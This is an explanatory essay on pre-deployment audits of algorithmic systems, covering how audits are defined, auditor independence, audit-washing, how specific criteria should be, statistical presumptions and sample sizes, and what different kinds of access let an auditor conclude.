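# Auditing Algorithms Before They Are Used: Accountability and What Audit Standards Should Require

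## What a pre-deployment audit is and how it is meant to create accountability

In an algorithmic audit, someone who did not build a computer system checks it against stated expectations, so that the people responsible for it have to answer for how it behaves. A pre-deployment audit takes place before the system is used on real people. Such systems rank job applicants, flag benefit claims, match faces, score defendants' risk of reoffending or, in the case of large language models, answer questions from the public. The people affected can rarely see how the systems work.

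The practice grew out of the financial audit, in which a company has to hand its records to the auditor, and the audit study, which social scientists developed from the 1960s to find out whether American employers and lenders were obeying new civil rights laws. In an interview for Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa uses "AI audit" in a sense closer to the audit study, to mean probing a system from outside, usually without its owner's cooperation, and inferring how it works from its outputs. Metaxa's early example is SABRE, the booking system that American Airlines developed in 1960. Rival airlines noticed that their flights were repeatedly missing from its search results and compiled the evidence. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned the bias.

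Outsiders can test a system only if they have access to it, and before release they usually don't. Like an accountant auditing a company's books, a pre-deployment auditor therefore depends on the owner's cooperation or on a law that compels it.

### Four parts of a definition

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) surveyed audits by academics, journalists, law firms, regulators and others. To decide what to count, they defined an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, with the stated or unstated aim of accountability.

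Independence means that the assessors are operationally separate from the team that engineered the system. This is a weaker requirement than the word suggests, since employees of the same company can meet it if their work is separate enough from the engineers'. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) suggests using "evaluation" or "assurance" instead of "audit" when the product team checks its own work.

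An audit's target must be concrete and named by the auditor, and ideally linked to real use. It can be a dataset, a model, a finished product, or the product together with the people who operate it. Birhane and colleagues accept some stand-ins, but not a hypothetical model that researchers trained just to study it. For example, they accept an audit of the exam-monitoring product Proctorio that examined the open-source vision software the product uses.

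Expectations can be as loose as a list of ethical principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for hiring. Under that rule, selecting one group at less than 80% of the rate of the group with the highest rate is a sign of adverse impact. The definition requires a stated expectation because otherwise there is nothing to compare the measurements with.

Accountability is the hardest part to define. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in its legal and political sense, meaning that those responsible face consequential judgement for what a system does. Birhane and colleagues accordingly leave out papers that study fairness only in theory. But they allow the aim of accountability to be implicit, which leaves readers to guess at it. Only 14% of the academic audits of products, models and algorithms they counted had the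 word "accountability" in the abstract.

Other definitions leave out one or more of these parts. The Marquand House Collective, in a 2026 MIT Press book that Diakopoulos quotes, define an audit as a rigorous and systematic evaluation of claims, expectations or standards, which leaves out both independence and accountability. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) keeps independence and adds that an audit rests on evidence, but usually gives compliance as the purpose. Under either definition, a careful test that nobody acts on is still an audit. Birhane and colleagues' definition makes action the purpose of an audit, though it does not guarantee action either.

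### From a stated expectation to a decision

For an audit to make anyone answerable, someone must first state what the system has to achieve. The auditor must then test the system against that statement and judge whether the result is good enough. If it isn't, whoever controls the system must restrict or stop its use. Finally, outsiders must get enough information to check all of this.

A hypothetical county wants to buy software that screens applications for housing benefit and rejects those it classes as ineligible. Before testing starts, the county sets a limit of 2% on the share of eligible applicants the tool may wrongly reject in each application language. An auditor runs the tool on 4,500 old applications from people whom caseworkers had confirmed as eligible. The tool rejects 60 of the 4,000 applications in English (1.5%) and 30 of the 500 in Spanish (6%), so the auditor reports that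 it fails for Spanish. The county lets the tool screen only English applications, sends the rest to caseworkers, and publishes the limit, the counts and the restriction.

Accountability can fail if any one of these steps is missing. If the county sets no limit in advance, the vendor can point to the pooled figure of 90 wrong rejections in 4,500, or 2%, and call it low. If nobody runs the test, the county has only the vendor's word. If the auditor reports both error rates without judging them, a busy official may well read 6% as acceptable. If the auditor calls it a failure but nobody has a duty to respond, the tool goes live in Spanish anyway. And if the county publishes only the words "independently audited", outsiders can't tell that a restriction exists or notice when a later official drops it. An audit with a missing step can be worse than no audit, because it gives the tool credibility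 it hasn't earned, a problem critics call audit-washing.

Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, a study of audits of DNA-analysis software, divide the work into five stages:

- Audit scope: the auditor settles what the target is and which issues to investigate first. In the county's case, that includes deciding whether to test the software alone or together with the caseworkers who will use it.
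- Standards identification: the auditor articulates the criteria that the system has to meet, such as the 2% limit.
- Performance analysis: the auditor gathers data on how the system performs.
- Post-audit judgment: the auditor and the auditee, the organisation under audit, discuss the results and turn them into actions or consequences. Both the verdict on Spanish applications and the restriction belong here.
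- Audit communication: the auditor documents the design, the methods and the results.

They take these stages from Ojewale and colleagues, who developed a seven-stage framework by sorting 390 tools that auditors use or could use. Well over a hundred of the tools help with performance analysis, while two help with communicating results. A count of tools is a rough proxy for effort, and the search found mostly English-language and Western tools, but the search's limits are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Builders of audit tools have concentrated on measurement. Jin and colleagues insist that an audit does not end with measurement, because the auditee still has to face consequences or act on the findings.

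### Neighbouring kinds of check

People often use *audit* to mean any check on an AI system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, defines its terms more precisely. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or an organisation, and verification means confirming that a specific claim is true. Assessment covers either or both. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based assessment that gives other people assurance.

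A benchmark test, which scores a system on a fixed set of tasks, is an evaluation in this vocabulary. Auditors routinely use benchmarks, but a buyer can learn very little from a score of 91% until somebody has said what score the intended use requires and what will happen if the system falls short.

People who carry out an impact assessment ask whom a system might harm and how, often in qualitative terms and before anyone has set a passing threshold. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) distinguishes this from a "criterion audit", which it models on how financial auditors check a company's statements against accepted accounting standards. Each can inform the other. The county's worry about Spanish speakers, for example, might first come up in an impact assessment and then become a numerical limit in the audit.

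Certification is a formal statement that a product meets a standard, and an audit may supply the grounds for it. The two are closely linked in the European Union's conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before sale. For some high-risk AI systems, as Verma and colleagues describe, a notified body (an organisation that a member state has authorised for the task) examines the technical documentation and the development procedures. A certificate leaves out much of the detail, so its readers may take it to promise more than the auditor checked. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this problem the "expectations gap", in which the public believes that an audit guarantees, for example, the absence of fraud, while the auditor works to a narrower mandate.

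Monitoring begins after release. Monitors look for changes in the system or the company behind it that would invalidate an earlier audit's conclusions.

### Who does the auditing

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) classifies auditors by their relationship to the auditee. First-party auditors are the auditee's own staff. They have the most access and are well placed to get faults fixed, but they rarely publish their findings. One exception became public in 2018, when the press reported that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.

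Second-party auditors are contractors. Costanza-Chock said in an interview for Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?* that these auditors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements, which stop them from revealing the problems they find. Third-party auditors have no contract with the auditee and can publish what they like, but they have the least access. The news organisation ProPublica acted as a third-party auditor when it showed that a commercial risk score falsely flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants.

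People disagree about when these labels apply. The hiring-software company pymetrics paid for an audit of its product, had several employees co-write the paper on it, and marketed the result as a third-party audit. Many researchers in the field objected in an open letter.

People with no commercial stake also label auditors differently. Birhane and colleagues class any auditor with a contract as internal, including firms the auditee hires. Verma and colleagues call recognised audit firms external. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, "third-party" auditors may work under confidentiality obligations and with deep access to a company's secrets, provided they are independent and their conflicts of interest are managed. The same hired firm could therefore be called second-party, internal, external or third-party, depending on the author. Who pays the auditor and who decides what gets published are more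 informative than these labels.

Auditors with no tie to the organization they audit are rare before deployment. As Diakopoulos points out, outsiders have to learn that the system exists, and then somebody has to invite them in or a law has to require their presence. As a result, the auditors who are freest to speak tend to be the last to examine a system.

Birhane and colleagues conclude that an audit's effect depends less on its timing and the type of auditor than on its goal, target, design, communication and scope. They base this on documented cases from several professions, but in many of those cases nobody recorded the effect, so the ranking is a judgement rather than a measurement. It is plausible, though, because internal auditors with early access often cannot persuade their own managers to act.

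### What a check before use can catch

Auditing a tool before release is meant to keep a faulty one from reaching the people it would hurt. Verma and colleagues warn that when an audit comes only after release, repairs may come late, and harm that an earlier audit might have caught can spread in the meantime. Diakopoulos considers pre-deployment tests particularly necessary for failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for.

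But before a system is in use, an auditor can only test it under assumptions about how people will use it. The result is a forecast that depends on those assumptions being right. The county's old applications cannot show whether caseworkers will overrule the tool or accept its rejections without question, or whether some eligible people will stop applying once they hear that software decides. An auditor could study how caseworkers respond by having real caseworkers use the tool during the test, but studying whether people stop applying has to wait for real applicants.

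The system will also keep changing. *Frontier AI Auditing* makes this point about the most capable models, which developers keep changing through new products and new ways of letting the models act on their own. An assessment from a single moment can quickly become outdated or incomplete. Audits also miss some harms no matter when they are done. Birhane and colleagues name the chilling effect of surveillance and the concentration of corporate power, which build up gradually and have no obvious threshold to test against.

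### Whether audits create accountability

Much of the support for audits rests on the idea that they make companies and agencies answerable. Farley and Lansang (2025), in a note for a Harvard law journal, argue that auditing could deliver accountability for the impacts of AI, provided that governments mandate the audits and professional auditors follow established standards under government oversight. Verma and colleagues go further and write that auditability, which means that a system can be independently assessed, "ensures" that others can hold the system's designers, operators and buyers to account.

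Diakopoulos, writing in November 2026, claims much less for audits. On this view, an audit produces only information. Any accountability comes from what Diakopoulos calls forums, such as civil society or citizen groups, which have to understand the information and use it. The auditor's job is to make the findings hard to dispute, since an auditee who can attack the method can more easily argue about what the result means. Independence and access matter because they improve the evidence, but someone else still has to make the decision.

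The record mostly supports Diakopoulos. Birhane and colleagues found that only a subset of audits led to the accountability that auditors wanted. One of their cases is HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates and commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. HireVue later announced changes, including an end to facial analysis, but only after an advocacy group had filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission. Similarly, in the SABRE case, the rival airlines had the evidence, but the Civil Aeronautics Board imposed the ban. Two cases are weak evidence, though, and in both the audit may have contributed much to the outcome by supporting the complaint or the investigation.

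The two positions also overlap, because the government oversight that Farley and Lansang call for would itself be a forum in Diakopoulos's sense. A pre-deployment audit has an advantage over an audit of a system already in use, because it comes before the decision to release the system, and a law or contract can make that decision depend on the result. If the county's purchasing rules forbid using the tool in any language in which it exceeds the 2% limit, officials cannot ignore the auditor's finding without breaking the rules. Someone still needs the authority to enforce those rules, and outsiders need enough published detail to notice if they aren't enforced.

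## Proposed designs for an adequate audit

Researchers, auditors and policy analysts have published several designs for an audit that would hold someone to account. They argue from principle, from the practice of older industries and from their own experience as auditors. Their proposals help show how an audit is supposed to work and where it might fail, but none of them measured whether companies that adopted a design then released fewer harmful systems.

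### Auditing from inside the company

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) described an audit that a company's own staff would carry out while their colleagues were still building the product. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. Auditors would check the product against the company's own AI principles, since no general standard existed at the time. The paper illustrated the process with a fictional consultancy that had two clients. One wanted software to screen for child abuse, and the other wanted a photo booth that takes the picture when someone smiles.

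The first of five stages is scoping. The product team gives the auditors its requirements document and a statement of the principles it intends to follow. The auditors do little with the system itself at this point. They write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, in which they rate how severe the possible harms are. The worst outcome for the photo booth is an excluded or dissatisfied customer, whereas a child can die if the screening tool misses a case, and a false alarm can break up a family.

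In the mapping stage, the auditors record who is responsible for what and interview the engineers. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering in which a team lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each failure. For the photo booth, they would note that it may fail people with autism or people from cultures with different norms about smiling.

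Next, the auditors use a checklist to collect the documents the engineers should already have written. These include a model card, which describes how a model was built and how it performs for different groups, and a datasheet on the training data. The photo booth's datasheet shows that about 78% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under. If any documents are missing, the auditors can sometimes make the product team write them.

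During testing, the auditors feed the system inputs chosen to provoke the failures on their list, then chart each risk by likelihood and severity. In the last stage, reflection, they compare the results with the company's principles. Auditors and engineers together write a plan to reduce the risks. The auditors also write a summary report, supported by a file of all the documents produced so far. Raji and colleagues borrowed the idea of this file from the medical device industry, where US law requires manufacturers to keep their development process auditable.

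The audit can inform a decision to abandon a product, and in the example the consultancy may well cancel the child abuse tool. But Raji and colleagues leave that decision to the company, not the auditors. They also don't specify how good a result has to be. They write that engineers will want to know how close to parity two groups' error rates must be, and suggest that people working on AI ethics could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering. Until such thresholds exist, an auditor can report a disparity, but there is no agreed point at which it counts as a failure.

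They favor using employees as auditors because employees have access that outsiders lack and can act earlier. Companies treat training data and intermediate versions as trade secrets, but employees can open the files, trace a failure to its source and get the engineers to fix it before launch. The documents these employees produce can later help an outside auditor.

The weakness of internal audits is that employees judge their employer's product against their employer's principles. Raji and colleagues concede that critics call such principles vague, and that internal auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest" with the people they audit. They reply that a fixed and openly described procedure makes the result more credible, and that internal audits in aviation or pharmaceuticals are only one part of a larger system of required checks. The second point also counts against internal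 audits of AI, because few AI products in 2020 faced the other checks. Companies can also easily disband internal teams. The AI Now Institute, a US research institute critical of the large technology companies, notes that Twitter lost its ethics and accountability team after Elon Musk took over, and that Microsoft laid off its entire AI ethics and society team in March 2023.

### Criteria that an outsider can check

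Khoa Lam and five colleagues set out the criterion audit in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. In this kind of audit, an outside auditor determines only whether a system meets the requirements of a particular law or standard. The auditor can work from documents that an internal team has produced.

Before an auditor can judge whether a system complies, someone has to break the requirements down into criteria that the system must all satisfy. The auditor must be able to verify or observe each criterion with the evidence available during the audit, and to give an unambiguous opinion on whether the system satisfies it. If two competent auditors can read the same file and disagree, a company can hire the more lenient one, a practice known in finance as opinion shopping. Lam and colleagues warn that little currently prevents this in AI auditing.

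Lam and colleagues derived a set of criteria from New York City's law on hiring software, which requires an independent audit for disparate impact, meaning large differences in how often a tool favours different groups. Before it can calculate anything, a company has to make several choices, such as whether "selected" means invited to interview or hired, and whether to use last year's applicants or those from a special test. Lam and colleagues turned each choice into a criterion, so the company must define the favourable outcome and the dataset and show why each definition is appropriate.

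Lam and colleagues arrived at 14 criteria. Eight cover the calculation, three cover whether someone at the company is accountable for bias and has done the job, and three cover a risk assessment. The last six go beyond what the law explicitly requires. Lam and colleagues added them because they think nobody can trust the figures without knowing how the company arrived at them. For example, if the risk assessment shows that recruiters are much more likely to contact candidates on the first page of results, an auditor can check whether the company's metric takes page position into account. An auditor who sees only the final ratios would miss this. Deriving criteria from a law therefore takes a good deal of judgement, and another firm could read the same law and include only the first eight.

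Once the criteria are settled, the company submits its evidence, such as test results, policies and the charter of its risk committee. The auditor forms a preliminary view, then checks that the evidence is genuine, for instance by examining communication logs or watching an employee rerun a calculation. The published report must state which criteria the system met, the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion. The system then receives a certificate showing whether it passed.

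In this version the auditor checks the company's own tests instead of testing the system. Lam and colleagues also allow direct testing, but they prefer checking the company's tests, partly because it is more efficient and partly because auditors who run the tests end up judging their own work. They accept that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. Their point about independence is weaker than it looks, because a company that runs its own tests also decides what not to look for.

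All six authors work for BABL AI, a for-profit firm that has used the framework for audits under the New York law since 2022. They disclose this and say wide adoption of audits is in their business interest. Their experience is a good reason to believe them about what an auditor can check in practice, but a weaker reason to accept their preference for checking documents, since that method also lets a firm audit the most systems.

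### Turning "consider bias" into a criterion

The table shows progressively stricter versions of a hypothetical requirement that the vendor of a hiring tool "consider bias". The second, third and fourth rows adapt criteria from Lam and colleagues, and the last goes further than their criteria. The last two rows use the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The four-fifths rule is based on this ratio.

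| Requirement | Evidence that would satisfy it | What the vendor could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Consider bias. | Minutes of a meeting where bias came up | Release the tool without measuring anything |
| Identify the risks of bias at every stage, from design to use. | A dated risk assessment covering each stage | List the risks and measure none of them |
| Make a named person or committee responsible for bias, with influence over changes to the product. | A charter, and records of the work done | Appoint someone who never asks for a change |
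| Disclose the impact ratio for every group, and justify any ratio below 0.8. | The data, the calculation and a written justification | Justify a low ratio and release the tool anyway |
| Publish the lowest acceptable impact ratio before testing. Do not release the tool while any group is below it. | The dated limit, the calculation and the release record | Choose an easy limit, in public |

If the tool selects 120 of 400 men (30%) and 66 of 300 women (22%), the impact ratio for women is 22 divided by 30, or about 0.73. The vendor can pass any of the first three requirements without calculating this ratio. It passes the fourth if the auditor accepts its justification, so the outcome depends on the auditor. With a published limit of 0.8, the tool fails the fifth, and any auditor with the same file would have to report the failure.

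The last requirement makes the vendor commit to a measure and a limit before seeing the results, and outsiders can criticise those choices. It doesn't settle whether selection is the right thing to measure or whether 0.8 is the right limit. It also covers only the groups somebody thought to count, so a tool could pass while screening out disabled applicants.

### Audit-washing

Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu wrote the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* in 2022, when several governments were starting to write audits into law. They compare audit-washing to greenwashing because a company takes credit for having been audited without doing the work to justify it.

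One of their examples bears directly on audits against a company's own principles. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to pay an outside assessor to compare the company's practices with its own goals. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, but during the same period several courts ruled against the company in cases that included possible violations of wiretapping law.

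Facebook's civil rights audit failed in a different way. In 2018 the company commissioned outside auditors led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union. Their final report, published in 2020, called some of Facebook's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, replied that Facebook would adopt more of the proposals but not "every change they call for". The auditors had shown their independence, but nobody had set in advance what would count as failing or what would happen if Facebook failed. The audit examined a company already operating and was not mainly about algorithms, but an audit of an algorithm before launch could lack the same terms.

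Goodman and Tréhu conclude that any rule requiring an audit has to answer four questions:

- Who carries out the audit, with what qualifications, independence and access to data?
- What do they examine? It could be the model alone, or also the people who use it and the managers who chose its goals, and it could be at one stage of development or several.
- Why are they doing it? The rule should name the law or norm that the system has to meet, and there has to be a consequence for falling short.
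- How do they judge the system, by what methods and against what standard?

A bill proposed in Washington, DC, in 2021 would have answered some of these questions but not others. It would have required businesses to audit their own algorithms for discrimination in areas such as housing and credit, and report to the attorney general. The purpose was clear because civil rights law already defined illegal discrimination, but the bill left the method to the businesses. Goodman and Tréhu think self-auditing might be enough where the legal standard is that clear. The Netherlands did better. Its Court of Audit published a framework, applied it to nine algorithms that government bodies were already using, and reported in 2022 that only three met the requirements. Goodman and Tréhu still found the method too unclear for easy comparison with other audits.

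These cases show that a good answer to one of the four questions doesn't make up for a missing answer to another. Goodman and Tréhu chose them to make a point, so the examples aren't evidence of how common audit-washing is.

### How specific a standard should be

People who write about audits disagree most about how to conduct them. Specific requirements are easier to check, while flexible ones let an expert adapt the audit to an unusual system.

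Researchers support the case for specific audit requirements by pointing to problems with vague ones. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms, but the rules on evidence require little more than that it be relevant, sufficient and reliable. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found significant inconsistencies in method. Nobody had defined terms such as "plain and intelligible language", so platforms and auditors used their own interpretations. In their study of DNA software, Jin and colleagues warn that a standard requiring people to "consider" or "address" a problem lets them comply with little or no testing.

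Experts don't always welcome the freedom either. One auditor told Ojewale and colleagues about having to piece together criteria from several standards, and another said they "would love some guidance".

By contrast, *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a proposal for bringing civil society into European AI audits, argues against what it calls hard standards. Ethical questions depend on context, so a fixed rule will often fit badly. Companies look for loopholes in fixed rules, and new kinds of AI may need tests that nobody foresaw when the standard was written. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, traditional standards also take years to update, while AI capabilities can change within months. Goodman and Tréhu add that a standard can become a ceiling, because companies have little reason to exceed it.

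Most of these writers see dangers in making audit standards either too loose or too strict. Solarova and colleagues warn that too much standardisation would be rigid. Lam and colleagues say that overly broad requirements are ineffective, while overly restrictive ones turn the audit into a checklist exercise.

Raji and colleagues recommend avoiding yes/no questions in checklists, because people tick the boxes without thinking, whereas Lam and colleagues want every criterion to end in a clear yes or no. Both recommendations can be right. Open questions are better for finding a failure nobody has listed yet, but once a company has promised to keep a failure below some level, an outsider needs a yes/no question to find out whether it did.

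Jin and colleagues propose that a standard can leave the threshold open as long as it requires the audited organisation to state one precisely enough that a test could show the organisation missed it. They also want standards to specify who is responsible for each task, the minimum work required, and any step that a later requirement depends on. For example, if a standard requires tests to cover the cases a tool will handle in use, no one can check compliance until someone has written down those cases.

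A duty to publish a limit before testing deals well with the worry about changing technology, because the duty won't go out of date when a new kind of model appears, even if the limit does. It deals less well with gaming, since an organisation can set itself a limit it is sure to meet. As a partial answer, Jin and colleagues propose involving people other than a standard's users in writing it, because users will tend to ask for flexibility. In forensics, those people would include defence lawyers.

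Auditors will have to use some judgement under any standard, and *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a way to check it. A new oversight body, modelled on the board that oversees financial auditors in the United States, would inspect the work of AI auditors. It might, for example, have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. If the two reach different conclusions, either one of them did poor work or the standard is too loose.

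### Who does the work and who chose the goal

The AI Now Institute doubts that better procedures will be enough. It argues that audits place the main burden of accountability on "those with the fewest resources". Outside researchers must find the harm, often using data the company controls, and proposals to involve affected communities rely on unpaid or poorly supported work by the people the system has hurt. Large companies, meanwhile, develop their own audit tools and can absorb an audit as a cost of doing business. The institute also fears that audits distract from stricter rules and from the question of whether a system would be just even if it worked perfectly.

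It favors inspections by regulators who look for a breach of a clearly defined standard and can question executives. One example is the Australian competition authority's examination of the travel site Trivago. It also describes governance audits as promising. These require a company to document how it makes decisions about its algorithms.

The point about resources applies best to audits by outsiders such as journalists and academics. The designs of Raji and colleagues and Lam and colleagues require the company to produce most of the evidence. Somebody still has to read the report and press for action, though, and that work may well fall to the same underfunded groups. Inspections can also come too late. Trivago was already in use when the regulator examined it, so the inspection couldn't have kept a faulty version from the public.

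The two sides also agree on more than their tone suggests. Auditors can't write verifiable criteria for a law that doesn't define harm, and one of AI Now's main complaints is that standards of harm are vague. Lam and colleagues call auditing "only one piece" of responsible AI and say it won't solve every accountability problem. The two sides disagree mainly about whether audits displace stronger rules or help prepare for them, and neither offers data on that.

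In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (August 2026), Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that most audits start too late, after an institution has decided what its system is for. Their main example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. They write that it was "competently predicting the wrong thing", because it predicted each patient's future health costs as a stand-in for medical need. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Researchers calculated in 2019 that using a measure closer to need would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

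Ragnedda and Ruiu propose a "power test", in which auditors establish who defined the problem and what alternatives those people considered, including not automating at all. Auditors would also record who controls the data and the model, who gains, who bears the errors, and whether the people affected can get a decision corrected. Ragnedda and Ruiu don't want a new agency to run the test, because parts of it already exist in impact assessments and government risk frameworks, and regulators could add the rest.

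Technical testing exposed the fault in the health algorithm, but only because the researchers measured something other than the target the developer had chosen. They compared the health of patients with the same score. An auditor who checked how accurately the tool predicted costs would have passed it. The 2020 internal audit also reviews the intended use before any testing, although the company decides whether its own goal is acceptable.

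Much of the power test would also satisfy Lam and colleagues' demand for verifiable criteria. An auditor can check whether a hospital recorded who chose cost as the target, what else they considered, and their reasons. It is harder to verify whether they chose well, because people can reasonably disagree about who should get extra care first. Ragnedda and Ruiu want affected communities to have standing to influence that choice before deployment. They note that the fundamental-rights assessment in the European Union's AI Act encourages such participation only "where appropriate".

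## What tests and access can prove about a system before use

An auditor has to judge from a limited number of tests whether a system meets the criteria, so some judgements will be wrong even if the criteria are carefully written. How often these errors occur and whom they favour depend on choices that a standard can specify or leave to whoever pays for the audit.

### What the auditor assumes at the start

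*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from an assumption about the system and gives it up only if the evidence against it is strong enough. In the paper's notation, f is the system and g(f) is the amount by which it exceeds the limit, so the system complies when g(f) ≤ 0. For the hypothetical county's benefit tool, g(f) is the share of eligible applicants the tool rejects, minus the 2% limit.

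An auditor who starts with a presumption of compliance passes the tool unless the tests show that its error rate is above 2%, while one who starts with a presumption of non-compliance fails it unless the tests show that the rate is no higher than 2%. Cen and Alur compare these starting assumptions to legal presumptions because whoever wants to overturn one bears the burden of proof.

Suppose the auditor has 200 Spanish applications from people whom caseworkers had confirmed as eligible, and accepts at most a 5% risk of wrongly overturning the starting assumption. A tool with a true error rate of exactly 2% would wrongly reject eight or more of the 200 just under 5% of the time, so an auditor who presumes compliance will fail the tool only if it makes at least eight mistakes. The same tool would make no mistakes about 1.8% of the time, and one or none about 9% of the time, which is above the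 5% limit. An auditor who presumes non-compliance can therefore accept only a perfect score. A tool that makes five mistakes passes if the auditor presumes compliance and fails if the auditor presumes non-compliance.

Both presumptions lead to errors. If the auditor presumes compliance, a tool with a true error rate of 4%, twice the limit, will pass about 45% of the time, and eligible families will lose their housing benefit. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, a tool with a true error rate of 0.5% will fail about 63% of the time, and the county will keep paying caseworkers for work the software could have done well. Testing 2,000 applications would make both mistakes very rare. With only 200, someone has to decide which mistake is worse. There is a good case for making the vendor prove that the tool works before release, since nobody depends on it yet.

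The presumption also affects what companies are willing to hand over. Cen and Alur point out that a company presumed compliant gains nothing by supplying more data, because it keeps that presumption when there is little evidence. Under the opposite presumption, the company fails the audit unless there is enough evidence that it complies.

They find this problem in the rules for New York City's law on hiring software, which require enough historical data to make a bias audit "statistically significant" but don't specify what the auditor should presume. A significant result can overturn the starting assumption but never confirm it. If an auditor presumes that a hiring tool complies, and it does, collecting more data won't produce significant evidence of compliance. A standard that requires such evidence has to presume non-compliance and set the limit a tool must stay within to comply.

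Repeated audits make a pass even weaker evidence. If each audit has a 5% chance of passing a tool that is just over the limit, a vendor that commissions 20 audits on separate samples has a 64% chance of at least one pass, and could publish only that one. A standard can prevent this by requiring vendors to disclose every audit they commission, including those they fail.

### How many tests are enough

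The arithmetic is simplest when a system passes every test. If it fails on a share p of the cases it meets in use, and the auditor draws n test cases independently from the same population, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A system with a failure rate above the bound would have less than a 5% chance of passing every test. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same bound, unless there are very few tests.

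| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 17 | 16% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

After 40 clean tests, an auditor still can't rule out that the system fails one time in 14. That rate may be acceptable for a photo booth that detects smiles, but not for a tool that screens for child abuse. If a standard requires "sufficient testing" of hiring tools or DNA software without setting a tolerable failure rate, no one can check whether a tool meets it. The tolerable rate determines the minimum number of tests. The county's 2% limit requires at least 149 clean tests, and more if the tool makes any mistakes. A single failure in 300 tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

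The bound applies only to the population the auditor sampled. If 17 of 300 clean tests are Spanish applications, the bound for Spanish speakers is 16%. The test cases must also be independent. Fifty copies of one application with different names can show whether the tool reacts to names, but for most other faults they count as little more than one test.

If the test cases don't resemble real use, the bound can be badly wrong. Suppose all 300 applications were typed, but in use one in five arrives as a phone photo of a handwritten form, and the tool wrongly rejects 15% of those. Its overall error rate is then at least 3%, three times the bound. Testing more typed applications wouldn't reveal these errors, and would make the auditor more confident in the wrong bound.

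*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) points out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. An audit that relies on tests assumes that they resemble actual use. This is reasonable for benefit applications from one county if the auditor samples them properly, but much less so for a chatbot, because its users can type anything and some will try to break it. A phrase that gets around the chatbot's safeguards might not occur once in 100,000 ordinary conversations, but could then spread online in a day.

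### When the organisation chooses the data

Outside auditors often have to work with whatever data they can get. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated how this affects one of the simplest audit tasks, measuring a gap between two groups. They trained one model to predict reoffending among people released on parole in Georgia and another to predict who had public health insurance in New York. They measured each model's racial gap on records held back from training, then degraded those records in ways that a reluctant or privacy-conscious organisation might, and measured again.

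Small samples sometimes made the wrong group look disadvantaged. When the model predicting reoffending flagged Black and white people at rates that truly differed by seven percentage points, this happened in over 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500.

Leaving out an important predictor made large gaps look smaller, and an auditor who doesn't know which predictors the model uses can't tell that one is missing. Synthetic data, artificial records generated to imitate real ones, gave worse results. With records from one of the four generators, treatment appeared equal however large the real gap was. An organisation could hand over such data and get credit for cooperating while concealing the disparity, perhaps unknowingly.

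Summary counts of correct and incorrect predictions for each group remained reliable even after the researchers added random noise to protect privacy. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used such counts to compare how a fraud-detection algorithm for childcare benefits had treated men and women, and the comparison served as evidence of indirect discrimination in proceedings against the government. But an auditor who has only the counts by sex can't check how the algorithm treated single mothers.

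Zaccour and colleagues used two datasets and created the largest gaps artificially, so their percentages won't carry over to other systems. Their results are still a good reason for a standard to specify what data the auditor receives instead of only requiring the company to share some.

### What each kind of access can show

With *black-box access*, an auditor can only submit inputs and see the outputs. *White-box access* also lets the auditor inspect the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and intermediate calculations, and train the model further. Casper and colleagues use the term *outside-the-box access* for access to information about how the developer built and tested the system. Each row of the table describes what one kind of access contributes by itself.

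| Access | What the auditor can conclude | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | How this system behaves on the cases tested and, if they are representative, a bound on its failure rate | Why it fails, and failures nobody thought to look for |
| White-box: weights, internal calculations, further training | Whether stronger attacks or further training bring out hidden behaviour, with some evidence of causes | Whether the developer acted responsibly |
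| Outside-the-box: training data, code, design records, internal test results | What the developer meant the system to do, what problems it found and how it responded | How the finished system behaves |

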